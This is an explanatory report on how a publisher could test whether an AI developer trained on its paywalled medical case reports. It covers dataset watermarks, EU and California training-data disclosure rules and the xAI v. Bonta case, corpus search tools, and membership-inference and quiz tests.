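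All versions of a text must come from the same process, because language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text than to human writing, and comparing an author's original with a machine's rewording therefore gives a biased result. Rastogi and colleagues further trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens, in which each of four marked test sets appeared once and made up less than 0.001 per cent of the data. The p-values ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁶, and about 600 items were enough for a p-value near 10⁻³. For 500 marked abstracts of scientific papers, in a training set with half as many tokens, the p-value was about 3 × 10⁻¹².

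Whether the rewording is good enough depends on the material. Rastogi and colleagues asked scientists to judge 40 reworded abstracts of their own papers. The scientists accepted 24 unchanged, preferred 4 to the originals, and wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one. At that rate, an editor would have to correct 6,000 of the publisher's 20,000 reports. The test also requires token probabilities.

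Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, avoid that requirement. They draw 250 secret pairs of common words at random and have a language model lightly edit each document so that paired words appear together more often. They then ask the suspect model for 20,000 short texts and check whether the secret pairs occur together more often than other possible pairs. Because the pairs were drawn at random, they can calculate the false positive rate, as in the rank test. They fine-tuned four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 marked questions and detected the marker in 58 of 60 runs at the 5 per cent level. A rival method that also needs only generated text detected it in 36. They could detect the marker in all four models when marked text made up 3.3 per cent of the fine-tuning data, but only in the two larger models at 0.7 per cent.

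The edits changed the text less than full rewording, and an AI judge found that they left the answer to the question unchanged in about 96 per cent of cases. That is good for a set of exam questions, but a 4 per cent error rate in the publisher's collection would mean 800 altered reports.

### Marking images and video

The term "radioactive" comes from *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020), which changed photographs too slightly for people to notice but shifted the features that image classifiers compute from them in a consistent random direction. A classifier trained on the photographs shifts in the same direction, and the owner can calculate how unlikely that shift would be by chance. The test gave a p-value below one in 10,000 when only 1 per cent of the training images were marked.

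Video is harder, because developers cut, crop and sample it before training. *VICTOR* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds faint computer-generated noise to every frame of about 1 per cent of the videos in a dataset, then publishes the marked copies and keeps the originals private. It compares a suspect model's outputs on the two versions. Its audits were up to 100 per cent accurate. The method avoids backdoors, an older kind of marker that makes a trained model misclassify anything containing a hidden trigger, because anyone who learns the trigger could exploit it.

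In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed protective marks on images. They found that researchers had tested most of the marks only against opponents who adapt little or not at all, and that there was little evidence beyond controlled benchmarks.

### How a marker can disappear

Repetition makes a marker easier to detect in the model, but also easier for the developer's software to remove. Most developers remove duplicate documents, which does not affect a trap repeated inside one book. Some also remove long passages that recur across documents. Cui and colleagues ran such a filter over three kinds of marker, and it removed about half of the identical 100-token passages. It missed random strings of ten characters, which were too short, and the pie documents, which were all worded differently. They then built a filter to find markers, using how often each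 short phrase occurs and how predictable it is. It caught the strings and the repeated passages, but not the pie documents, which resembled ordinary text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models (2024)* proposes a compromise in which the owner inserts slightly different copies of one trap, though Cui and colleagues note that varied copies leave a weaker trace.

Paraphrasing threatens watermarks more than small edits do. Huang and colleagues' word pairs mostly survived random deletions, synonyms and added emoji, but they acknowledge that thorough rewriting can erase any statistical signal. A developer might rewrite its data to hide the source or to produce cleaner training text. Markers that depend on meaning may survive rewriting better. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data (2026)* reports an AUC above 0.86 after full paraphrase for canaries that steer a document's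 topic, but it takes its estimates of detectability from earlier studies.

A copyist can go further and generate a new dataset that resembles the original but contains none of its items. *DIPBox* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists radioactive marks among the methods that cannot withstand this. It also reports that ordinary copying is common. One public set of brain-tumour scans, whose licence forbids derivatives, shared between 49 and 100 per cent of its images with four other sets. It was uploaded after them, so it may itself be the copy.

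Someone could also plant the owner's marker elsewhere to discredit the test. *SLIM (2026)* lists such spoofing among the weaknesses of watermarks that rely on rewording most of a dataset. Its own method adds a few passages with nearly identical openings and unrelated continuations. A model trained on them becomes unusually uncertain about what follows such an opening. Huang and colleagues object that such passages distort the content. The passages would also be out of place in a case report.

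A marker can reveal only copying that takes place after it is added. If a developer copied a publisher's reports last year, a string that the publisher adds today will not be in the developer's copy. The publisher can still mark new reports and a revised edition of the old ones to detect later copying.

### Which marker the publisher should choose

The publisher's best choice is a simple form of the comparison between published and unpublished text. In each report, an editor picks three or four sentences that contain no clinical findings and writes two versions of each, such as "Her daughter came with her to the clinic" and "She came to the clinic with her daughter". Both versions are true, so neither misleads readers. The publisher tosses a coin to choose which version to release and keeps the other in a locked file. The sentences are ordinary prose with no repeated text, so filters are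 unlikely to remove them.

The rank test, with two candidates in each draw, gives an exact false positive rate. If the publisher reissues all 20,000 reports and the model did not train on them, the released version should have the lower loss in about 10,000, with a standard deviation of 71. The probability of a count of 10,400 or more would be below one in a hundred million. The sentences must stay behind the login, because a model might otherwise be trained on someone else's quotation of them.

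The strength of the trace is less certain. Rastogi and colleagues reworded whole texts, so rewording only a few sentences per report would leave less to measure. Their results suggest that the method would work if the developer fine-tuned a medical model on the reports, but might fail if the reports were a tiny part of a web-scale training run. The publisher would also need the model's token probabilities, which it could get from released weights or through a court-appointed expert.

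If a chatbot returns only text, the publisher should add an invented fact with no medical content to the collection. This could be a prize for contributing doctors, with its name, its town, its founding year and the flower on its medal each drawn from a list of 50. A few hundred reports could mention the prize in their end notes, each in different words. The licence should tell subscribers that the collection contains some fictional entries unrelated to patients, without identifying them. The publisher would then ask the chatbot about the prize with web search switched off.

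The publisher could also toss the coins separately for each subscriber, so that the pattern of sentences in a model points to the hospital whose copy leaked. With 500 subscribers there are 500 patterns to test, and the chance that at least one reaches 10,400 in 20,000 by coincidence rises to about four in a million. Two subscribers who compared their copies could find the sentences that differ and rewrite them.

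## Reading public disclosures and searching open datasets

A publisher whose reports leaked before it marked them has to start with what is already public. An EU law and a California law require developers to describe their training data, and anyone can search several of the large open datasets that developers use.

### The EU summary, field by field

The EU's AI Act requires developers, which it calls providers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their models' training content (Article 53(1)(d)). The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage from initial training to fine-tuning, but not material that a model retrieves while answering. OpenAI's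 *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's EU release, is an example of the form completed by a large developer.

| Part of the form | What the developer must enter | What OpenAI entered |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | One of three size bands for each medium | The top band for text (more than 10 trillion tokens), images, audio and video |
| Public datasets | Name and link of each "large" dataset; a general description of the rest | Common Crawl, without a link or dates; broad categories for the rest |
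| Private datasets | For those licensed from rightsholders, only yes or no and the medium; for others, the name if publicly known, or else a general description | "Other", with a note on partnerships; unnamed third-party data |
| Crawled data | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domain names by volume | GPTBot; March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of site, but no domain names |
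| User data | Whether the developer trained on it, and from which products | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic and other data | Models that generated training data; any other sources | Three named GPT models and several unnamed ones; examples written by professionals |
| Processing | How the developer respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | Obeys robots.txt; filters that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers |

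If someone had posted the reports in a public dataset, the developer would have to name that dataset only if it exceeded 3 per cent of all the public data used for that medium. For a developer that took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens, or 15,000 times the size of the fictional publisher's collection. Even Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books, holds only about 25 billion tokens. OpenAI names one dataset, Common Crawl, a non-profit's web archive that adds a new snapshot every month or so, but does not say which snapshots it used. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most developers leave out this detail, so owners cannot look up which pages the training set contained.

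A data broker could instead have sold the reports to the developer. The Commission asks for little detail about licensed datasets because the rightsholders, as parties to the contract, already know about them. But an owner whose files someone else sold is not a party to the contract and may not know about it. The developer would only have to describe such a dataset in general terms, unless its name was publicly known. OpenAI's description of its private data, "a diverse set of domains and contexts", is too general to show whether the reports were included.

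OpenAI states that it did not design GPTBot to get past logins or paywalls. If that is right, the crawler took nothing from the publisher's own site, though it could have found copies on an open university page. A list of domain names might have shown whether OpenAI had crawled that university, but the AI Accountability Lab reviewed 39 summaries in August 2026 and found that no developer had listed the sites it crawled. The dates OpenAI gives begin more than two years before the company existed, so the entry must cover something besides GPTBot's own work. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a domain missing from the list. Developers need not reply, but the publisher should still ask about its own domain and those of any universities that have left reports on open pages.

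The entry on user data gives the publisher its best lead. If a doctor pasted reports into a personal ChatGPT account whose settings allowed training, those reports may be in the model's training data. The publisher can ask its subscribers whether their staff do this. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* also finds this field informative, since OpenAI and Meta tick yes and several open developers tick no. It finds the size bands nearly useless, because a small open model and a leading commercial one both fall into the top band for text.

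The publisher suspects a medical chatbot, however, and a smaller firm may have built it by fine-tuning someone else's model. Such a firm must publish a summary only if it changes the model enough to count as the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines set the indicative threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 20,000 reports would use a tiny fraction of that, so the publisher might find a summary for the original model but none for the chatbot.

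Many summaries are missing or thin. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each document on up to 242 points. Apertus, a Swiss public research model, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, with full marks for its account of public datasets. Microsoft's document on its Phi-4 model earned a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

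By early December the AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, showed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack a required one. Small open developers have the highest grades, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta get between C+ and D+. The graders count optional fields as compulsory, so a D+ does not prove a breach of the law. Nobody compares the answers with the data, so even an A+ summary could be false. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal information requests in August 2026. The Office may check whether a developer completed the form correctly, but not whether the developer used a particular work.

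### California's twelve topics

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. It covers systems released since 2022, and the summary must address twelve topics. The developer must give the sources or owners of the datasets, explain how they serve the system's purpose, and describe the type of data points and their number, which may be given as a range. It must state whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or aggregate consumer information. It must also describe any cleaning or processing, say when the data were collected and first used, and disclose any synthetic data.

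This law could help the publisher more than the EU's. It covers companies that materially change a model by fine-tuning it, so the maker of the medical chatbot would have to provide a summary. The duty to give "sources or owners" also has no size threshold. From an entry such as "clinical case reports from a hospital network, collected 2023 to 2025", the publisher could work out which subscribers to question and which years of download logs to read. But a developer can describe its sources very broadly and still call the result high-level, and the question about copyright is almost useless because nearly any large text dataset contains something under copyright.

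An illustrator may want to know whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, was trained on a particular drawing. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, concludes that a training-data summary may offer a dataset source and a collection period to check, but that the California law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025 and posted its own summary the next day. According to PPC Land (2026), the company called the summary a high-level disclosure that revealed no trade secrets.

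### xAI v. Bonta

The defendant is Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that a model is only as good as its data, that developers spend heavily to find sources their rivals lack, and that the law would give those rivals "a roadmap". The company made three constitutional claims.

xAI based its main claim on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. US courts can treat trade secrets as property, so forcing a company to publish one can be a taking. LawAI explains that the outcome depends on whether the owner reasonably expected the information to stay confidential when developing it. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had such an expectation for data it gave a federal agency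 while a statute promised secrecy, but not for data it submitted under a later statute that allowed disclosure. The retroactive reach of AB 2013 therefore helps xAI, because a developer that built a dataset in 2023 had no warning of the law. Developers have had warning since the governor signed it in September 2024.

xAI's second claim was that the law compels it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and should have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. It also called the law too vague to follow, since "dataset" and "data point" have no statutory definition.

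Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI could sue, because it had disclosed as little as it thought it could and California would not rule out enforcement. But he found its trade-secret claim too abstract, because xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Litigants can usually file such details under seal, so xAI could still fix this.

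The judge was less certain about xAI's free speech claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the summaries are probably commercial speech, because they help customers choose between products. California would then have to show only that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under this test, but not a likelihood. He also found xAI's vagueness claim unlikely to succeed, noting that the company used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

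The judge upheld the law, for now, because it serves customers rather than data owners. A customer may want to know that a model was trained on case reports, but has little use for a list of 20,000 titles. A requirement that developers answer owners' questions about individual works, as proposed in California's AB 412 and the federal TRAIN Act, might need to be defended on other grounds.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Bonta replied that the law requires "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which often opposes government restrictions on speech, supported California. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should review laws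 that promote accurate information about commercial products less strictly. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The law remains in force in the meantime.

### Searching open corpora

No summary lists individual documents, so the publisher must look for its reports in the datasets themselves. Large open collections of text, or corpora, such as C4, the Pile, RedPajama and Dolma consist largely of filtered web pages, many from Common Crawl. Researchers have made several of these corpora searchable.

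Infini-gram, which Liu and colleagues released in 2024, searches about 5 trillion tokens for an exact phrase in a fraction of a second. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. The list therefore groups all occurrences of a phrase together, as a dictionary groups words with the same first letters. A program finds them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 43 steps for 5 trillion tokens. If a search takes 20 milliseconds, the publisher could check three phrases from each of its 20,000 reports in 20 minutes.

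Search phrases need to be distinctive. "The patient was discharged on day five" will turn up in many other documents, but a run of ten words that combines an odd symptom with an unusual turn of phrase probably won't. Searching for several phrases from each report makes it more likely that at least one will match, even if someone has edited the copy or a PDF converter has moved hyphens and line breaks. The publisher should leave out anything that might identify a patient, because it is sending the phrases to someone else's computer.

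Exact search fails if somebody has reworded the text throughout. To find near-duplicates, a program cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. It measures the similarity of two documents as the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. A 1,000-word report has about 1,000 runs. If a copyist changes 40 scattered words, each change alters five runs, so the two versions still share about 800. They contain about 1,200 distinct runs between them, so their similarity is 800 divided by 1,200, or about 0.67.

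Comparing every report with billions of documents this way would take too long, so engineers use a shortcut called MinHash. The program puts all possible runs in a random order and notes which of each document's runs comes first. Every run in two documents is equally likely to come first, so the chance that both have the same first run equals their similarity. The program repeats this with 100 random orders, divides the results into 20 groups of five, and fully compares a report only with documents that match it on all five results in at least one group. The altered report would qualify with probability 1 − (1 − 0.67⁵)²⁰, or about 94 per cent. A document with a similarity of only 0.1 would qualify about once in 5,000 times. The publisher would have to download the corpus, but could save work by discarding non-medical documents first.

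OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds the longest and most distinctive passages of a model's answer that occur word for word in the model's training data, and within seconds shows the user the documents containing them. It works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes all their training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the model to write the passage. A publisher could still establish that its work was used to train an OLMo model by searching the training data directly, whereas with a closed model it can only search other people's corpora for text from the chatbot's answers.

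The publisher can also search Common Crawl by web address. Each snapshot has an index of its pages, so the publisher can look up a university's website, see when the crawler copied a page, and download the copy. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses that GPTBot uses, so the publisher can check its server logs for genuine GPTBot visits.

Pirate libraries need a separate search. Sites such as Library Genesis and Sci-Hub distribute millions of books and journal articles without permission, and *The Atlantic* has built public search tools for Books3 and Library Genesis. OpenAI says it uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude. This approach would not necessarily catch a pirated report reposted on an unlisted site.

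### Licence labels on public datasets

Suppose the search finds 4,000 of the publisher's reports in a dataset called "open clinical cases", on a popular hosting site, with a label that permits commercial use. A developer may reply that it relied on the label. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre and colleagues audited the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. They traced each dataset from the hosting site back to its original source and compared the licence terms. On popular hosting sites, more than 70 per cent of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the existing labels were wrong, often because they were more permissive than the creator's terms. Even after tracing the sources, they found no licence for about 30 per cent of the datasets.

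A label is therefore weak evidence that the publisher gave permission, and a developer that relied on it without checking took a known risk. Whoever uploaded the reports could not grant rights they did not have. The audit covered only fine-tuning datasets, but a medical chatbot builder would be looking for those. Before asking the site to remove the page, the publisher should save it, its version history and the uploader's name, since these may identify the subscriber who leaked the files.

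### What a match or a blank is worth

A match in a public corpus shows that the developer could have obtained the material. It becomes strong evidence of training if the developer has named the corpus as training data. In 2023 Meta wrote that it had trained its first LLaMA model on Books3, and authors who found their books in that corpus sued the company in what became Kadrey v. Meta. Developers now rarely name specific datasets.

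Without a name, the inference is much weaker. Suppose the publisher finds 300 of its reports in one Common Crawl snapshot, copied from a university's website. If the developer used half of the snapshots and its filters kept one page in ten, the chance that a particular report reached the model would be about 5 per cent. The chances for the 300 reports are not independent, because a filter that rejected one page from the site would probably have rejected most of the others. A match can even damage the publisher's case. If the publisher accuses a hospital of passing the reports to the developer, the hospital can answer that they were already on an open web page.

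A search that finds nothing is poor evidence that the developer did not use the reports. Open corpora contain only part of what a large developer trains on, and none of its private purchases or its users' uploads. Searches also miss scanned pages, translations and thorough paraphrases. Even a list a developer prepares for a court may be incomplete. In one copyright case, Meta identified nine magazine issues over 17 years as training material, and the judge said such a low number "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

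A search that finds nothing is more useful when the chatbot has already repeated a distinctive passage. If the passage appears in no open corpus, web search or pirate library, it more likely came from the licensed copies, though it could still be on a page that no search covers. The publisher can then check its download logs, starting with the subscribers who downloaded the report containing the passage.

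## Testing a model's behaviour for signs of training use

If the fictional publisher's reports carried no marker when they leaked, and no public corpus contains them, the publisher can still test how the suspect model behaves. Models usually handle text from their training data slightly differently from other text, and researchers have spent about ten years developing ways to measure the difference. This difference is useful as evidence only if the auditor knows how the same model would have behaved without the reports, which is very hard to find out for a commercial model.

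### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set out the problem and a method that needs only queries to the model. They trained "shadow models", which imitate the target, on data they chose themselves, so they knew which records each had trained on. They used these to build a classifier that could tell a model's output on a training record from its output on a new one, and applied it to the target. They tested it on models that predicted shoppers' habits, each trained on 10,000 records, and the median accuracy was 94 per cent for those built on Google's service and 74 per cent for those built on Amazon's. On hospital discharge records from Texas it was over 70 per cent. These were small classifiers, and small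 training sets are easy to overfit, meaning that a model predicts its own training examples much better than new ones, whereas a large language model may read each of its trillions of training tokens only once.

The simplest test for a language model is a loss threshold, where the auditor flags any text whose loss is below a chosen number. This test mostly flags predictable prose and misses unusual reports even if the developer trained on them.

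A likelihood ratio test corrects for this by comparing the model's loss on each text with the loss expected for that text. The auditor trains many reference models that resemble the suspect, some on data that include the report and others on data that don't, and records each model's loss on the report. Suppose the losses average 2.05 for models trained with the report and 2.10 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. The auditor fits a normal curve to each group. If the suspect model's loss is 1.95, that value is about 1.9 times as likely under the first curve as under the second. This is only weak evidence that the suspect trained on the report, because the two groups of losses overlap so much.

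Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested membership inference at scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of a pool of web text, and used 128 reference models for each test. When the models read the data once, as in most large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, where guessing would score 0.5. Larger models were not consistently easier to test. Ten passes over the data raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model to 0.797. Longer texts, and texts that the model read late in training, tended to be easier to detect. For many texts, the verdict was close to random and could change if the researchers retrained the same model with its data in a different order.

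An outsider could not run even this test on a commercial chatbot, because it requires training imitations of the model on similar data. Hayes and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what less demanding methods could achieve in the same setting. Their models were far smaller than today's commercial ones, so the figures may not hold for those.

### Pooling weak signals

Dataset inference tests whether a developer used a collection as a whole, so a publisher doesn't need to establish whether each of its reports was used. The auditor measures a sign of membership, such as loss, on every item in the collection and on a comparison set of similar items that the developer cannot have used. The auditor then combines the measurements for each set and tests whether the combined results differ.

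Suppose that training on a report lowers its loss by 0.05 on average, as in the example above, and that losses vary between reports with a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing 100 published reports with 100 unpublished ones would probably miss the effect, because the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.07. If the publisher tests all 20,000 published reports against 1,000 that its editors prepared but never released, the standard error falls to 0.016. A gap of 0.05 is then about three standard errors, and a gap that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests.

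Pooling also makes any other difference between the sets easier to detect. If the editors withheld those 1,000 reports because they were badly written, a model trained on neither set might well give them a higher loss, and the gap would look just as significant. A larger sample makes the auditor surer that the two sets differ, but doesn't show whether training caused the difference.

### Quiz tests

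Quiz tests need only the model's answers, not token probabilities. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took passages from a book, had a language model paraphrase each one three times, and asked the suspect model which of the four versions was the original. Models tend to favour particular answer letters, so they asked every question with the options in all 24 possible orders, which meant a model that always answered A would score 25 per cent. They compared the book's score with the model's average on books published too late to be in its training data. ChatGPT picked the true passage from *The Hobbit* nearly 80 per cent of the time.

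The test identified suspect books with an average accuracy of 72 per cent on models that return only text. The developers had not disclosed which books they used, so Duarte and colleagues counted books from 2021 or earlier as suspect and books from 2023 onwards as unused. The accuracy therefore partly reflects how well the test tells old books from new ones. They also ran it on scientific papers from arXiv, a repository that developers are widely known to use. Single passages give a weaker signal than whole books. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores of only 58 to 63 per cent for the test on 600 separate passages with GPT-3.5.

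The best-known audit of this kind concerned books behind a paywall, as the fictional publisher's reports are. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) applied the quiz to 13,962 paragraphs from 34 books by O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher. Co-author Tim O'Reilly is affiliated with the company, so he had an interest in the outcome as well as lawful access to the text. The AUC measured how well the quiz scores separated books published before each model's training cutoff from those published later. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, it was 0.82 on paywalled text and 0.64 on publicly available text. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised the public text better than the paywalled text. GPT-4o Mini, a much smaller model, scored close to chance on both.

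Older and newer books differ in language and subject matter, as well as in whether the developer could have used them. The result for GPT-4o Mini partly addresses this problem, because that model has the same cutoff as GPT-4o and should benefit from the same differences, but a smaller model may also be less able to detect them. Publication dates are less likely to explain the gap between paywalled and public text, since both came from the same books, although the free samples may have been a different kind of writing, such as introductions. With only 34 books, the confidence intervals were wide, and Rosenblat and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

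Their audit also shows why the comparison with unused books is essential. The three models picked the true paragraph 31, 57 and 78 per cent of the time in books they could not have trained on, where blind guessing would give 25 per cent. The 78 per cent score suggests that a capable model can tell an author's prose from a machine's paraphrase without having trained on either, and newer models are probably even better at this. Duarte and colleagues had found that people did badly at the quiz and took this as a sign that a model's correct answers came from training, but skill at spotting paraphrases could also explain them. A score of 78 per cent on the publisher's reports could therefore be overwhelming evidence of training or no evidence at all, depending on how the same model scored on reports it had never seen.

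### Why the false positive rate cannot be bounded

Zhang and colleagues, whose proof of the rank test for random markers appeared earlier, argue that no test of this kind can prove that a developer trained a commercial model on unmarked data. To be convincing, the owner has to show that the test would rarely flag a model trained without that data. For a publisher's reports, this false positive rate is the probability that the test would still have flagged the model if the developer had trained it on everything except the reports. A researcher who controls the training data can measure the rate by training many such models, as Hayes and colleagues did. A publisher does not know what else the developer trained on, or how, and could not afford to repeat the training if it did. It has to estimate the rate in some other way, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each alternative.

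Data owners usually estimate the test's false positive rate by running it on texts that the model certainly did not train on and counting how many it flags. This can be a poor estimate of what the owner needs to know, which is how often the test would flag their own text on models trained without it. Suppose the text is a medical case report, and half of all possible training runs without it happened to include a review article that describes the same patient in similar words. Those models would give the report a low loss, so the test would wrongly flag it half the time. If no such article exists for any of the comparison texts, the owner would measure a false positive rate of zero.

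Another problem is distribution shift, meaning that the known unused texts differ systematically from the texts in dispute. Owners often take the unused texts from after the model's training cutoff, and a news article from 2023 may mention events that no article from 2016 could. A simple program can often tell such sets apart without using the model. According to Hayes and colleagues, several published tests reached an AUC of about 0.8 on data divided by date, but many of the same tests barely beat guessing on data divided at random.

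An owner can avoid the shift by comparing texts from just before the cutoff with texts from just after it. Researchers did this with scientific papers from the months on either side of the cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open model. The method tests only texts from just before the cutoff. It is also likely to miss real use, because a developer may have collected its papers a year before it finished collecting everything else, and because recent texts have had less time to spread across the web and be memorised. The later texts may also have been used. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include some material from after the official cutoff. The fictional publisher could not be certain that its rejected reports were unused either, since a doctor whose report it turned down may have published it in another journal.

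Some owners could use their own unpublished drafts instead. Maini and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a newspaper compare a model's behaviour on its published articles and on earlier versions. The final version is usually more polished, so it may be easier for a model to predict even if the model never trained on it. Zhang and colleagues add that publication itself changes the rest of the web. To find the true false positive rate in their Harry Potter example, an auditor would have to replace the hero's name everywhere it occurs, along with everything the books influenced, and train the model again. The same effect weakens some evidence used in court. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from Wikipedia.

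The argument applies to the fictional publisher's published reports to the extent that other people have written about them. If doctors cite a striking case in review articles and lecture notes, a model may be able to reproduce its details and some of its wording without having trained on the report. The publisher should therefore test with reports of routine cases that nobody has quoted.

Zhang and colleagues' argument depends on the training data being secret and retraining being too expensive. Neither is necessarily true of a small model fine-tuned from a public one. If a court gave an expert the medical chatbot's fine-tuning data and settings, the expert could fine-tune a hundred copies with the reports and a hundred without them, and measure the false positive rate directly. With that access, the expert would normally just search the data for the reports, so the experiment would be useful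 mainly if the developer had deleted some files but kept the rest.

### Synthetic comparisons and dataset fingerprints

One reply to the objection is to generate the unused examples. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, do this for image generators to estimate how much of a collection a developer used. They used another generator to make a new version of each image, which the suspect model could not have trained on. They passed the originals through part of the same generator, so that both sets carried the same technical traces, and measured signs of membership on both.

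The estimate treats the collection as a mixture of used and unused items. Suppose that half of the redrawn images score in a certain range, but only 35 per cent of the collection does. About half of the unused items should also score in that range, so they can make up at most 70 per cent of the collection, which means the developer used at least 30 per cent. On four image models of one type, with 1,000 images in dispute, the average error was between 6 and 13 percentage points, depending on the model and the formula. On a diffusion model, it was between 22 and 28 points. Auditing one of the models took 42.5 minutes on a single processor, whereas training one imitation of it would have taken more than 1,500 hours.

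An estimate like this could matter in a US copyright case, because one of the fair use factors is how much of a work the defendant used. But Łapacz and colleagues did not test the case in which the developer had used none of the collection, and their method overestimated small shares when the synthetic images were unadjusted. Given that error, an estimate of 10 per cent would not show that the developer had used any of the collection. The method would also be harder to apply to text. A model tends to treat the output of its own type as familiar, so the researchers had to redraw the images with a different type of generator, and their estimates were much worse when they used the same type. A publisher that paraphrased its reports with one language model to test another would have the same problem.

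Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* that a membership test can wrongly clear a developer that used the owner's data. They fine-tuned a model on 7,000 real conversations between doctors and patients, then ran a membership test that compared these with conversations written by ChatGPT. In every variant they tried, the test rated the ChatGPT conversations as more likely to be training data than the real ones, because the synthetic text was simpler and the model predicted it more easily.

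One proposed test checks whether a model's output as a whole resembles the owner's collection. An auditor first gives the model blank or neutral prompts and turns its answers into further prompts, because prompting with the owner's text could lead even a model that wasn't trained on it to imitate it. The auditor then scores how closely the answers resemble the collection in topic and in characteristic words, which are words much more common in the collection than in general language. The test flags the model if the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the score is above 0.5.

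Huang, Wu and colleagues tried this on three models of 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on medical text or court judgments. Averaged over the range of thresholds that worked well, the test detected about 96 per cent of real uses and gave false alarms in about 4 per cent of the other cases. It still worked when they paraphrased the data before training, or trained one model on the data and then a second model on the first one's answers. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial OpenAI model, on 3,000 entries from a medical encyclopaedia. It scored above 0.76 against that encyclopaedia and about 0.42 against unrelated medical text.

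These results are encouraging for the fictional publisher, whose case also concerns medical fine-tuning and a chatbot that returns only text. But the false alarm rate comes from comparisons between sources that are easy to tell apart, such as judgments from Delaware and judgments from Arizona. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on one part of a collection and scored it against a part it had never trained on, and the test flagged that part too. This helps an owner that does not know which files someone took, but it means that the test detects a kind of text rather than particular files. If the developer had licensed another publisher's case reports, written to the same template, the test might wrongly indicate that the developer had used this publisher's.

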